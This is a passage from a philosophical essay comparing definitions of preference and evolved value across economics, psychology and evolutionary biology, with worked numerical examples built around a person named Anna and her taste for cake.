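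A defender of revealed preference can say that we described the options badly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and once we count them separately the inconsistency disappears. This works only because we already know about the guest's manners, and the theory was supposed not to require such knowledge. If we may redescribe options however we like, no pattern of choices can count as inconsistent.

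Sen also argued that people sometimes act out of commitment, choosing what they think is right even though they expect to be worse off for it. Circumstances can also make people's choices differ from their wishes. Li connects this to the attitude-behaviour gap, psychologists' term for the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do, and notes that people may be constrained by their environment or trading one value off against another. An engineer who watched Anna take the smallest slice at every office party might wrongly conclude that she likes small slices.

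Daniel Hausman brings the agent's reasons back into the definition of preference. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation. It is comparative because to prefer something is to prefer it to something else, and total because it covers everything the agent considers relevant, including duties and manners as well as pleasures. In everyday speech, Anna might say that she would prefer to stay at home but has promised to visit her aunt. If the promise settles the matter, then in Hausman's sense she prefers to visit.

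On this definition, preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. If Anna buys carrot cake because she wrongly believes it contains no sugar, her choice doesn't reveal that she prefers sugary cake. We can learn her preference from her choice only if we know what she thought she was choosing.

If Anna's preference takes in every consideration, including her promise, satisfying it need not make her happier or better off, so a preference in Hausman's sense can't serve as a measure of welfare without further argument. The definition is also hard to meet. People may have total evaluations of a few important alternatives, but they probably haven't weighed everything relevant to most of the options they face, and a rat hasn't weighed reasons at all.

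### Internal states that guide action

In *The Descent of Preferences*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2018) defines preferences as internal states that represent the expected values of outcomes an animal can detect or anticipate, or of actions it can perform. Rats have preferences under this definition, which doesn't require an animal to be conscious of these states or use them in reasoning.

He argues that animals evolved preferences because actions have many kinds of costs and benefits. Suppose a thirsty animal sees a watering hole with a predator nearby. Drinking would bring water but risk death, and would use time and energy that could have gone into finding food. If the animal's brain represents the net value of each available action, it can compare them despite these differences. The values have to change with the animal's condition and surroundings, so drinking should rank higher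 when it is dehydrated, and running away when the predator moves.

Such a system takes a lot of resources, so selection won't always favour it. Spurrett expects it where an animal can use the same muscles or other capacities for different things, where no simple cue reliably indicates the best action, and where the benefits outweigh the resources needed to run the system. The genetic variation needed to produce it must also exist. Preferences would be useless in a car's airbag, which only does one thing. Some animal behaviour doesn't need them either. Sea slugs would eat their own eggs, but a hormone they release while laying suppresses eating, so they don't need to rank their eggs below other food.

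Spurrett cites an experiment by Platt and Glimcher (1999) in which monkeys chose between targets by looking at one and received juice as a reward. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, activity in the brain regions that control eye movements varied with the expected return from each target. Later experiments found that neurons of this kind also tracked the value of social rewards. These findings are evidence for internal rankings that compare quite different goods, and they make it harder to claim that brains never use a common currency. They don't refute Walasek and Brown, who deny only that a single scale covers everything.

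*The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) describes a narrower definition from the philosopher Kim Sterelny's book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Sterelny uses "preference" only for a representation of a goal in the outside world, and an animal that has one can work out how to reach that goal. He contrasts preferences with drives such as thirst, which signal that the body is no longer in the state it needs to be in.

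Sterelny thinks most animals can manage with drives. Rivals and predators can benefit from deceiving an animal, but the parts of its body all depend on its survival, so selection should make their signals honest and clear. A built-in order of priority can usually settle conflicts between drives. Preferences become useful when an animal has many possible actions or a goal that no single sensation can identify. *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a blog post about Sterelny's book, gives his example of social status among primates. The situations that raise a primate's status have no sight or feeling in common, so the animal has to keep track of social relationships.

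Spurrett replies that honest signals can still be unclear. For example, artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. On the human nose, receptors for cold outnumber receptors for warmth by about eight to one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors, so the brain has to combine many signals to tell whether the body is cold. Even with perfect signals, an animal would still have to choose what to do. A cold animal could shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and the best choice depends on what it would give up for each. A fixed order of priority ignores these tradeoffs. For instance, an animal that always put thirst before hunger would abandon a large meal for a sip of water.

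This dispute is partly about words. Spurrett grants that if drives represent the strength of an animal's needs, they do roughly what he says preferences do. But he thinks planning is the wrong test for whether an animal has preferences. In his view, motivation exists to rank actions by their returns, and planning applies the same ranking to imagined situations.

They also disagree about people. Sterelny doubts that the preferences we attribute to one another correspond even roughly to states of the brain. If he is right, Anna's choice of cake may come from a collection of quick procedures and reveal no underlying ranking. Spurrett is more optimistic, but he doesn't expect a complete and consistent ranking either. Brains save effort by comparing groups of options before individual ones, and some urgent behaviours bypass comparison. Brains also represent an option's value relative to the other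 options, so adding a few poor options can make two good ones seem closer in value.

### Preferences constructed when someone asks

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested whether people have a stable ranking that different questions can uncover. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they gave students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected winnings. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected winnings are

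0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 and 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

The students first chose a bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students in the first experiment (73%) set a higher price on the riskier bet whenever they had chosen the safer one. Reversals in the other direction were much less common. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who suspected that the result came from poor experimental methods, ran their own version with real money in 1979 and found the reversals again.

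Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that the two questions lead people to weigh the bets differently. Someone naming a price in dollars starts from the prize in dollars and doesn't adjust enough for the odds, whereas someone choosing between bets pays more attention to the chance of winning. Slovic and others later argued that people often construct a preference when they are asked for it. If so, neither the choices nor the prices give the students' "real" ranking. The students might not be able to tell us either, since Sela and Simonson (2025) argue in *The feeling of preference* that feeling a preference doesn't merely reflect how strong or accessible an underlying preference is.

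Others think stable preferences exist but are hard to discover. According to *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), people have to learn their tastes through experience, and they never learn some of them because trying something new means giving up something else. That could explain why Anna doesn't know whether she likes an expensive fruit she has never eaten. It explains the reversals less well, because the students could see all the odds and prizes.

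Alternatively, people may have a stable ranking but process quantities imprecisely. Oprea and Woodford (2026) review models of this kind in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* and point out that the resulting biases may be the best a brain can do given its imprecision. The errors in these models are systematic, so unlike purely random errors, they could produce reversals that mostly go one way. If such a model is correct, an observer who knew how the errors arose could in principle recover the ranking from noisy choices.

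The reversals don't show that people construct all their preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the bets' expected winnings, so a small change in emphasis could reverse people's ranking. If one bet had been worth ten times as much as the other, most people would probably have both chosen it and priced it higher. Similarly, Anna would rank cake above gravel however she was asked, but her ranking of a slightly higher salary against a slightly shorter commute might depend on the method of asking.

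### Tastes adapted to reduce costly mistakes

*Preferences as Heuristics* (Mohlin and Rigos, 2024) treats preferences as adaptations themselves. This complicates the division between evolved values, which selection shaped long ago, and present preferences, which depend on current conditions. Samuelson and Swinkels had already shown that a preference can compensate for mistaken beliefs. Mohlin and Rigos ask how the best preference changes with the agent's environment, and extend the analysis to games between several people.

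Their agent decides whether to take some action. Let x be how much better off it would be, objectively, if it took the action. The agent also has a taste κ for the action, which can be negative, so it experiences a difference of x + κ. It makes mistakes, but fewer when the difference it experiences is large. If q(x + κ) is the probability that it takes the action, the best taste is the one that maximizes

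E[x × q(x + κ)],

where E is the average over the situations in the agent's environment. A stronger taste makes the agent less likely to miss a good opportunity and more likely to act when it shouldn't. The best taste balances these two kinds of mistake according to how common and how costly they are. As in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent that never made mistakes would do best with no taste at all.

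One of their applications is honesty. Suppose that telling the truth is better than lying by 1 unit where others are likely to catch a lie, and worse by 1 unit where they aren't. Suppose also that q(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), a standard rule for noisy choice. With no taste for honesty, a person makes the wrong decision about 27% of the time. In a town where 80% of situations are risky for liars, the best taste for honesty is about 1.8. Someone with that taste tells a lie that doesn't pay in only about 6% of the risky situations, but tells the truth in about 69% of the safe ones, where lying would have paid. On average they gain 0.62 units compared with always lying. A person with no taste for honesty gains 0.53, and one who never lies gains 0.60. In a town where only 60% of situations are risky, the best taste falls to about 0.4. (The choice rule is one that Mohlin and Rigos use as an example,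 and the numbers are an addition.)

Mohlin and Rigos prove that, when the environment changes in this way, the best taste moves in the same direction as the incentives. This need not hold if the payoffs change instead of how often each situation occurs. For instance, if needless honesty becomes less harmful to the agent, the taste for honesty can shrink rather than grow. A taste has most influence when the alternatives are nearly equal, so it could now cause many more of these mistakes, even though each does less harm. Mohlin and Rigos rule this out by assuming that the probability of acting doesn't change too quickly as the difference grows.

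Mohlin and Rigos connect the model to Gächter and Schulz's (2016) finding that people are less averse to lying in countries where fraud, tax evasion and corruption are more common. The finding fits the model, but it is only a correlation, and Mohlin and Rigos acknowledge that a weak aversion to lying could instead cause the corruption.

Their term "preference" covers two things that we have kept apart, though the two remain distinct in the model. κ resembles an evolved value because past payoffs explain its strength, while the ranking based on x + κ is closer to what we call a preference.

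However, it undermines the idea that whatever is adapted must be ancient. Mohlin and Rigos prefer to think of κ as spreading through culture and social learning, although they allow a biological interpretation. They also cite an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in which people who had played games under conditions that supported cooperation then behaved more generously in other games. If the experience changed their tastes, as Mohlin and Rigos suggest, then tastes can adapt within a single experiment. Anna's love of honesty could be an adapted taste in this sense without natural selection. An observer also sees only the combined effect of x and κ, so nobody could tell from one honest answer whether Anna dislikes lying or expected to be caught.

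### A working definition of preference

We can define a preference as an agent's current ranking of options, given its beliefs and whatever else carries weight with it. As in Spurrett's account, the ranking is internal and helps explain choices. "Revealed preference" still means a ranking that someone infers from choices, and the inference can be wrong. As in Hausman's account, duties affect the ranking if they carry weight with the agent. But the agent doesn't have to weigh reasons, so rats can have preferences. The ranking may have gaps or contain cycles. If a question leads someone to construct a ranking, they have that preference when they answer, but it may not last until the next question.

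On this definition, Anna's choice of cake need not conflict with what she told her doctor. She ranks one slice of cake above one piece of fruit, and being healthy above being unhealthy. She can have both preferences at once because a single slice hardly affects her health. But if she would rank a year of fruit above a year of cake and still chooses cake every day of that year, her preferences do conflict, and the definition doesn't tell us which ranking an assistant should follow.

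It also leaves out where a ranking came from, whether acting on it would be good for the agent, and whether the agent would keep it after thinking it over. Sotala argues that preferences can't define what people value.

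## How should evolved values be defined?

An AI meant to learn what people value and act on it would need an account of what values are. Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that the economist's notion of preference can't serve as that account, because it leaves out the reasons behind a person's decisions, which the AI would need to know.

In a test called Less Is More, a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats from the tray she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five, although they understand the rule. If we judged only by their choices, we would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. An adult addicted to a drug may want the drug and also want not to want it, and a single ranking of options leaves out one of these desires.

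One of Sotala's examples comes from property law. American law traditionally gave a landowner control over everything above the land, however high. Once there were aeroplanes, this would have let any landowner forbid flights overhead. Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Landowners lost little from the change, and it made air travel possible, which is presumably why it seemed sensible. In the same case, the Court ruled that very low military flights had taken part of a chicken farmer's property, so it kept the old rule's protection of people's use of their land. Someone who knew that landowners preferred unlimited rights, but not what they wanted the rights for, could not have worked out which of those rights to keep.

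These arguments work best against revealed preference. If a preference is an internal ranking, the three-year-old prefers five treats to two but fails to control her finger. The property example is harder to answer. An economist could say that landowners' basic preferences were for things like quiet and good crops, and that their view of airspace followed from these preferences and their beliefs. That is a good answer, but it involves looking for the reasons behind the stated preference, which is what Sotala wants.

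### Wanting without liking

Sotala also objects that preferences leave out what people experience. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain. Liking is the pleasure of a taste, while wanting is closer to appetite or craving. Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in their brains will starve in front of food unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips when they get sugar on their tongues.

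Anna could crave cake but hardly enjoy it, and her choices would look the same as those of someone who loved it. Sotala thinks that things we both want and like should count for more than things we only want, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and there are counterexamples. A father may want to get up at three in the morning for a crying baby without liking it, and few people would call that a compulsion.

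Wanting and liking may also separate less often than the rat experiments suggest. In *The Fox and the Grapes*, researchers put heavy wristbands on people who were bidding for snacks. With the wristbands on, people bid less for snacks that were physically in front of them, and their ratings of how much they liked and wanted the snacks fell in similar ways. The researchers found no evidence that wanting and liking were separate in this task. Ordinary snacks are a weak test, though. Wanting and liking could usually move together but still separate in addiction or after brain damage.

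### Estimates of effects on fitness

At least five definitions of value are meant to describe what lies behind preferences. The evolutionary psychologist Daniel Sznycer starts from the variety of things people value, and his lab's website lists honey, harpoons, friends, reciprocating saws and double-entry bookkeeping among them. *Value Computation in Humans* (Sznycer, 2022) defines a value as the mind's estimate of how something would affect fitness.

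Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues (2008), in *Internal Regulatory Variables and the Design of Human Motivation*, describe machinery that could produce such estimates. (Sznycer was one of the colleagues.) Foragers deciding whether to gather a food have to consider more than how rich it is. Models of what hunter-gatherers collect make better predictions if they include four quantities: the calories in each gram, the size of a typical haul, the time it takes to find and the time it takes to prepare. A simple way of combining them is

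(calories per gram × grams) / (search time + preparation time).

Suppose that a haul of nuts provides 3,000 calories but takes half an hour to find and two and a half hours to crack, while a haul of berries provides 800 calories and takes half an hour altogether. The nuts yield 1,000 calories an hour and the berries 1,600, so a forager with other things to do should pick the berries. (The formula and the numbers are an illustration and don't come from the chapter.)

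Tooby and colleagues infer that the brain stores these quantities, or proxies for them, as "internal regulatory variables" and combines them into a motive. They expect similar variables for social life, such as indexes of how closely related someone is and how much harm he could do in a fight. These variables are distinct from beliefs and desires, and more like the body's measure of carbon dioxide relative to oxygen, which produces a feeling of suffocation when it rises too quickly. Some feelings may serve to make such quantities available to many other mechanisms at once.

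The success of the foraging models doesn't establish all of this, because foragers could make the same choices out of habit or by copying their elders. Some neuroscientists doubt that brains usually compute values as quantities. They suggest that animals learn directly which action to take in each situation. If so, many choices don't depend on an estimate of value, although the monkey experiments Spurrett cites are some evidence that others do.

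This view also leaves unclear whether a value can be wrong. An estimate can be wrong, but Tooby and colleagues claim that valuations are neither true nor false. They give the example of a man whom many women find attractive but his sister finds repulsive, and ask which he "really" is. This example shows only that value depends on the valuer. Whether a shoe fits also depends on the wearer, but a buyer can still be mistaken about the fit. The children on the kibbutzim may have made this kind of mistake, if their minds registered unrelated playmates as kin.

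A bigger problem is that it's unclear which environment the estimate concerns. Anna's valuation of cake may be badly mistaken as an estimate of fitness today but accurate for the ancestral environment, which no longer exists. Or perhaps her brain only responds to sweetness, and "an estimate of fitness" is an observer's way of describing why this response used to increase fitness. The philosopher Walter Veit, quoted in *Consciousness at sea* (2025), makes the more cautious claim that pleasant and unpleasant feelings evolved as a common currency for choosing actions, and that this currency "reflects" how the actions affect fitness. Feelings could do this without anything in the animal estimating fitness, just as the width of tree rings reflects rainfall.

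### Stand-ins for natural selection

A vicarious selector can stand in for natural selection without representing fitness. In Heylighen's simplest example, a cell membrane lets food in and keeps toxins out. He follows Campbell in arranging selectors in a hierarchy, where those that evolved later are usually more abstract and concern the longer term. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can anticipate the pain walks around the bush. In people, the upper levels include beliefs, feelings and social norms.

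No part of this system adds everything up into a single score. Selectors deal with different problems on different timescales and can disagree, so Anna can be drawn to icing and also worry about her health. The upper levels are less reliable. Animals that ignored pain often died, so selection has tested pain for a very long time, but a social norm may be only a few generations old. If a norm works only when two older selectors beneath it also work, and each of the three works nine times out of ten, the whole chain works about 73% of the time (0.9³).

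Heylighen's broader definition of values, as systematic preferences, covers any criterion that people consistently use to rank options. He calls some values absolute, such as the rule that parents should always care for their children. Most are relative, such as a preference for sustainable goods, which a shopper may give up for something safer or more elegant. The broad definition covers the same things as the hierarchy of selectors only if we count every learned criterion as a stand-in for natural selection. Some systematic preferences also hardly seem to be values. Anna may always take the aisle seat on trains, but she wouldn't mention it if somebody asked what she values.

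### Concepts that carry feelings

On Sotala's own definition, people learn their values. He suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has previously received rewards, and that the person comes to value these situations for their own sake. Evolution determined what counts as a reward, which Sotala explains with the optimal reward framework of Singh and his colleagues.

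A learner needs such concepts because it rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Suppose that four situations each lead in one step to a fifth, which is rewarding. A learner that treats the four alike can apply what it learns in one to the other three. As evidence that learners do this, Sotala cites a DeepMind AI system that learned to play 49 Atari video games. When it played Space Invaders, it tended to represent two screens similarly if they were about equally promising, even if they looked different.

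The value of a concept then shows up as affect, a positive or negative feeling attached to it. Sotala points out that these feelings behave much like a value function in reinforcement learning. They change with the state of the body. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats short of salt both want it and like it, and they start to want it before they have tasted it in that condition. The feelings also spread from a bad event to whatever comes before it. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any situation in which a friend might invite them. Suppose seeing a snake has a reward of −10, each step is certain to lead to the next, and γ is 0.9. Then standing outside the reptile house has a value of −10, arriving at the zoo −9, and accepting the invitation −8.1.

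Anna may care about birthdays because she got cake and company on them as a child, which gave the idea of a birthday a warm feeling. She may still care about them after she gives up cake. Sotala calls a value intrinsic if it survives the loss of the original reward, and instrumental if it doesn't. However, a value function that worked properly would forecast no reward once the rewards had stopped. So Anna's intrinsic values are either forecasts that her brain has failed to update or things that have become rewarding in themselves, and the definition needs to be clearer about which.

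Focusing on liking may also be a mistake. Shenhav argues in *The affective gradient hypothesis* that affect is the only form of value that drives action. If that is right, even wanting without liking involves affect, and Sotala has less reason to leave such wanting out of his definition. Sotala admits that his framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, which was one of his complaints about preferences.

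### Something we can be wrong about

People often say things like "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it and it was disappointing." Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, take such remarks literally, as reports that the speaker had a false belief about her values. They define a person's values as a structure inside the mind, distinct from what the person says, what they choose and what feels good at the moment. Reward gives us evidence of our values, roughly as a thermometer reading gives us evidence of a fever.

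Their example is a first taste of escamoles, edible ant larvae. The eater enjoys them and concludes they are good. Then someone tells her what they are, and her disgust lowers her opinion. Hearing that they are healthy raises it again without any new sensation, because she already believes she values health. Finally, she reflects that she is automatically averse to insects in her mouth, so her disgust is poor evidence about her values, and she partly discounts it.

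The last step follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose she starts out thinking that escamoles are equally likely to be good or bad by her own values. She expects to feel disgust with probability 90% if they are bad and 10% if they are good, so after feeling disgust she should be 90% confident that they are bad. Now suppose she also has a reflex against insects that produces disgust 90% of the time whatever her values are. Then the probability of disgust is 99% if escamoles are bad and 91% if they are good, and her confidence that they are bad should be only

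0.99 / (0.99 + 0.91) ≈ 52%.

(The numbers are an addition.)

Wentworth and Lorell also give the example of a person who is embarrassed by what they considered the highest aim of life when they were a teenager. In a comment on the essay, a reader objects that this person's values have simply changed, and that we don't need to suppose a deeper value stayed the same. It is hard to see what could settle this. If someone hates coffee at first and loves it a month later, Wentworth and Lorell could say that the first sip was misleading evidence about the person's values or admit that the values changed, and they offer no test for deciding between these. Their main evidence is that we naturally talk about having beliefs about our values, but natural ways of talking can be misleading, as when we say that the sun rises.

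Wentworth and Lorell also differ from the working definition on evolved tendencies. If an aversion to eating insects is inborn (it may not be, since people in many cultures eat them), it is a good candidate for an evolved value under the working definition. Wentworth and Lorell instead treat the aversion as interference that makes the person's real values harder to see.

### What selection favoured a desire for

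The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau use natural selection to explain what mental states are about. They began developing this account separately in the 1980s, and it starts from biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped ancestors with hearts to survive. Papineau applies this to desires, arguing that a desire is for the result that led selection to favour it. Thirst is a desire for water because it spread by getting animals to drink.

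The difficulty is that selection favoured most desires because they led to a series of results. The taste for sugar led our ancestors to eat sweet things, which gave them calories, which helped them leave descendants. Defenders of the account usually rule out leaving descendants as the object of the desire. Every evolved desire helped with that, so if it were the object, Anna's taste for cake and her fear of heights would be desires for the same thing.

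The remaining candidates are sweetness and nutrition. Philosophers have debated a similar case, in which a frog snaps at small, dark, moving specks that are usually flies. Millikan holds that the frog's brain represents food, because only food benefited its ancestors. Karen Neander argued that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to such things. If we apply their reasoning to Anna's taste for sugar, an artificially sweetened drink gives her what she desires on Neander's approach but not on Millikan's.

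### Mistakes, changes and duplicates

We can ask the same four questions about all five definitions. One question involves a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson (1987), in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a person. Here, that person is Anna.

| A value is… | Can Anna be wrong about it? | Can it change during her life? | Would the duplicate have it? | What is its object when she craves cake? |
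|---|---|---|---|---|
| an estimate of effects on fitness | Yes, and the estimate itself can be inaccurate | Yes, as the cues change | It would have the same quantities, but it is unclear what would make them estimates of fitness | Descendants, which she estimates from cues such as sweetness |
| a stand-in for natural selection | Yes, since people are unaware of most of them | Inborn ones hardly change, but learned ones do | It would have the same mechanisms, but without the history that made them stand-ins | Sweetness |
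| a concept that carries feeling | Yes, if she misjudges how she will feel | Yes, through learning | It would have the same concepts and feelings, but no past rewards | Cake, or whatever else the concept covers |
| a structure she learns about from reward | Yes, and this is the point of the definition | Perhaps, but this is hard to tell from learning about it | Yes | Unclear, since her craving is only evidence |
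| the result that selection favoured a desire for | Yes, since she may know nothing about its history | Yes, if learned desires can have functions | No | Sweetness or nutrition |

An agent can misjudge what it values, or its values can lead it to something that does it no good. These two mistakes are easy to confuse. An animal that eats sweet, poisonous fruit has made the second, but it isn't mistaken about liking sweet things. Wentworth and Lorell are concerned with the first, and writers on evolution mostly with the second.

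The duplicate would reach for the cake as quickly as Anna does and enjoy it as much. Millikan and Papineau accept that it would have no desires, because selection never favoured its states for anything. Many people find this absurd. Papineau replies that he is proposing a scientific identification, like that of water with H₂O, and that an imaginary case can't refute one of those. The working definition has a milder consequence. The duplicate has Anna's tastes, but they aren't evolved values, since no ancestor's success explains them. A cook who wanted to please the duplicate would have no reason to treat it any differently. (If a machine had scanned Anna and copied her, past selection would explain the copy's tastes at one remove.)

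Under the working definition, Anna's evolved value is a liking for sweetness. The link between sweetness and calories helps explain why she has this value, but it isn't part of the value.

### What genes can specify

Selection can easily shape a response to sweetness, because taste receptors are in the same place in everyone. Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that selection can't so easily shape most of what people care about. He compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. Before training, they don't know which of the AI's circuits will hold its concept of a tree, so they can't yet write a program that finds the concept and checks how many trees the AI believes there are. Similarly, if the cortex starts out more or less random, as Turner thinks likely, genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and triggers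 fear. The same goes for thoughts about family or status.

Concepts might still form in predictable places in the brain, because everyone learns to see edges first, then shapes, then people. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind develop very differently. A genetically built circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in its usual place would fail in someone born blind, who would then lose whatever the circuit contributes to caring about others. He concludes that such a circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important reason why people care about each other.

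Turner doesn't deny that genes influence these values. Genes can work through the senses, since the nerve cells of the eye and tongue are in predictable places. They could build a crude detector for cute faces that is connected to the retina and triggers a reward, and the child would learn to value whatever tends to set it off. Imprinting in young birds may work like this, with a detector so crude that a gosling can become attached to a human. The monkeys that learned to fear snakes more easily than flowers may also have had such a detector.

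Some readers think genes have more access than this. One commenter on Turner's essay points out that older parts of the brain controlled fear and hunger before the cortex evolved. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from these older parts, so the thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon comes to trigger fear without any gene having to locate the thought. This is close to what Turner already allows, because the genes still work through signals in predictable places. More directly, genes could encode a few crude templates of, say, a tree, and then connect a circuit to whichever cells in the developed brain respond to them most strongly. Turner thinks evolution might manage something like this but finds it implausible. He puts the chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 3%, after earlier estimates of 4% and then 8%.

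*The heritability of human values* (2022) criticizes a theory that Turner helped to develop from this argument, because differences between people's values are partly genetic. But differences in mathematical ability are partly genetic too, and genes presumably contain no mathematics. Genes could affect both by changing how people learn. A commenter on the same essay guesses that describing our inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Nobody has measured either, but such a gap is plausible, because a short program can produce a very large network if it has enough data to learn from.

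Turner's argument is a problem for the kinship index that Tooby and colleagues propose. Research from the Sznycer Lab links altruism towards siblings to how long they lived together and to signs that their mother cared for both. A circuit that uses the mother's care as a cue has to recognize the mother, and genes can't contain a picture of her. The circuit might instead rely on the smell and voice of whoever feeds the child. So the index is possible only if simple signals like these are enough to compute it.

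### Values that no ancestor had

A definition that requires every evolved value to come from ancestral fitness leaves out much of what people care about, including Anna's love of honesty. Our ancestors on the savannah didn't keep double-entry accounts or give up meat out of concern for farm animals, and vows of celibacy are hard to explain as a way of leaving descendants. But if the definition includes everything an evolved brain can learn to value, then all human values are evolved and the word "evolved" adds nothing.

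Sotala answers that culture builds on evolved dispositions. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception. Most people immediately said this was wrong, then gave reasons that didn't fit the story, such as the risk of birth defects. Sotala suggests that an aversion like the one Westermarck proposed could make the very idea of incest feel bad, so that people condemn it in strangers as well as avoiding it themselves.

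Haidt also describes how culture could shape such feelings. Children may be able to develop many moral intuitions and gradually lose the ones that their culture neglects, much as they lose the ability to hear differences between sounds that their language doesn't use. Customs can also prepare people for new ideas. Temples in Orissa, India, have zones of increasing purity. Dogs and foreigners may come near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. Someone who has followed rules like these since childhood will later find the idea of sacredness natural.

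In *Tribal value acquisition*, Peter Carruthers proposes that people have an adaptation for acquiring their group's values. He compares an animal's need to track what is good for it with its need to see and hear accurately. Selection fixed the basic rewards for this purpose and also shaped the learning that attaches value to new things. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli, 2025) describes how learning could both change and preserve values. When the structure of a society changes, different behaviour is rewarded and people's values shift, but people also imitate each other, which slows the change and helps the group keep cooperating. *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects* (2010) reports that other people's opinions can immediately alter a very basic brain response to an object's value. This is evidence that social influence affects basic valuation, but not that it does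 so through an adaptation for learning values.

Another reply, from Millikan's theory, is that a new desire could get its function from the mechanism that produced it, as a chameleon's skin pattern does. The pattern may be one that no chameleon has had before, but it still has the function of matching the background, because selection favoured the mechanism for producing matches.

These replies help to explain how people can have values that their ancestors lacked, but they don't show that past fitness explains the content of those values. Humans probably evolved a capacity to learn language, but French itself is not an adaptation. Similarly, an evolved tendency to learn from older relatives helps to explain why Anna shares her grandmother's values, but if her grandmother had admired cunning, the same tendency would have led Anna to admire it too.

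Reflection can take people even further from their evolved tendencies. Someone who enjoys meat may give it up after thinking about how farmers treat animals. According to one theory that Sotala cites, her concern about suffering may have begun with an adaptation for looking after children, but she has extended it by argument to animals whose welfare did little or nothing for her ancestors. Following Haidt, Sotala describes people thinking about both sides of such a conflict until one feels right. The losing intuition may then weaken, which can affect how the person resolves the next conflict. So two people could start with the same intuitions and end up with different values because they considered the questions in a different order. If so, nobody could work out a person's considered values from her evolved ones alone.

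### Which definition to use

To explain why people crave sugar, or to predict which cravings will cause trouble in new surroundings, we need to know what selection favoured and under what conditions. The working definition suits this purpose, as do Heylighen's selectors, which add an account of the mechanism. Researchers can test Sznycer's estimates by varying a cue, such as years of living together, and seeing whether people's valuations change. Dearnaley's proposal to define human values through evolutionary psychology also requires a definition based on origins.

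Sotala's definition is more useful for predicting what a particular person will come to care about, since that depends on their own history of rewards. Wentworth and Lorell's definition has an advantage for advising Anna because it allows for her being mistaken about her values, which gives an adviser a reason to ask her to think again. It would be more helpful if they explained how to tell when she is right about them. The teleological account suits biologists and philosophers who want to know what an animal's desires are about when the animal can't tell them.

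We can keep the working definition of an evolved value, with two clarifications. The tendency doesn't have to represent or estimate fitness. And a readiness to learn certain fears can be an evolved value, as with the monkeys and snakes, but that doesn't make everything an animal learns an evolved value. So Anna's love of honesty is an acquired value, even if an adaptation helped her learn it, and she may reasonably care about it more than about sugar.

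## Why do values and preferences come apart in a new environment?

An evolved liking for sweetness stays much the same when the food supply changes. Suppose that a population of foragers can eat either sweet food or bland food. (The foragers and all of their numbers are invented.) Sweet food is usually ripe fruit, which gives 3 units of nourishment, but occasionally it is poisonous and costs 1 unit. Bland food always gives 1 unit. If sweet food is good with probability 0.9, it gives an average of

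0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 units.

Better-nourished foragers have more surviving children. Those who like sweet things gain 1.6 more units per meal than those who eat bland food, so after enough generations nearly everyone shares that taste.

Then the food changes. Most sweet things are now confectionery, which costs the eater 1 unit, and only one in ten is ripe fruit. Sweet food now averages

0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 units,

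so anyone who chooses it over bland food loses 1.6 units each time. A smaller change would have done no harm, because sweet food remains the better choice as long as it is good more than half the time.

Suppose Anna is descended from these foragers, and her taste for sweetness adds 2 units to sweet food in her ranking, on top of the nourishment she expects from it. If she believes sweet food is as good as it used to be, she ranks it 3.6 units above bland food. If she learns the truth, she still ranks it higher, but only by 0.4. If her taste added only 1 unit, learning the truth would lead her to prefer bland food by 0.6. So a preference can depart from an evolved value when someone learns that their surroundings have changed, provided the value isn't too strong. If Anna doesn't learn this, her preference and her evolved value still agree, and both lead her to food that is bad for her.

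Learning is hard when the harm takes a long time to appear. A poisonous berry makes people ill within hours, but diabetes takes years to develop, and by then nobody can say which cakes caused it. Selection is slower still. If one person in a hundred lacks the taste, and such people have 1% more children, they will need about 460 generations to become half of the population. For humans that is more than 11,000 years. (This assumes that each child simply inherits the trait from one parent.)

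Now suppose an assistant chooses Anna's lunch, and there is a third dish, a porridge that contains a fertility drug. Food is plentiful, so a unit of nourishment adds only 0.001 to Anna's expected number of children, while the drug adds 0.01.

| Dish | Sweetness (out of 10) | Nourishment | Extra children expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet food | 9 | −0.6 | −0.0006 |
| Bland food | 2 | 1 | 0.001 |
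| Porridge with the drug | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0105 |

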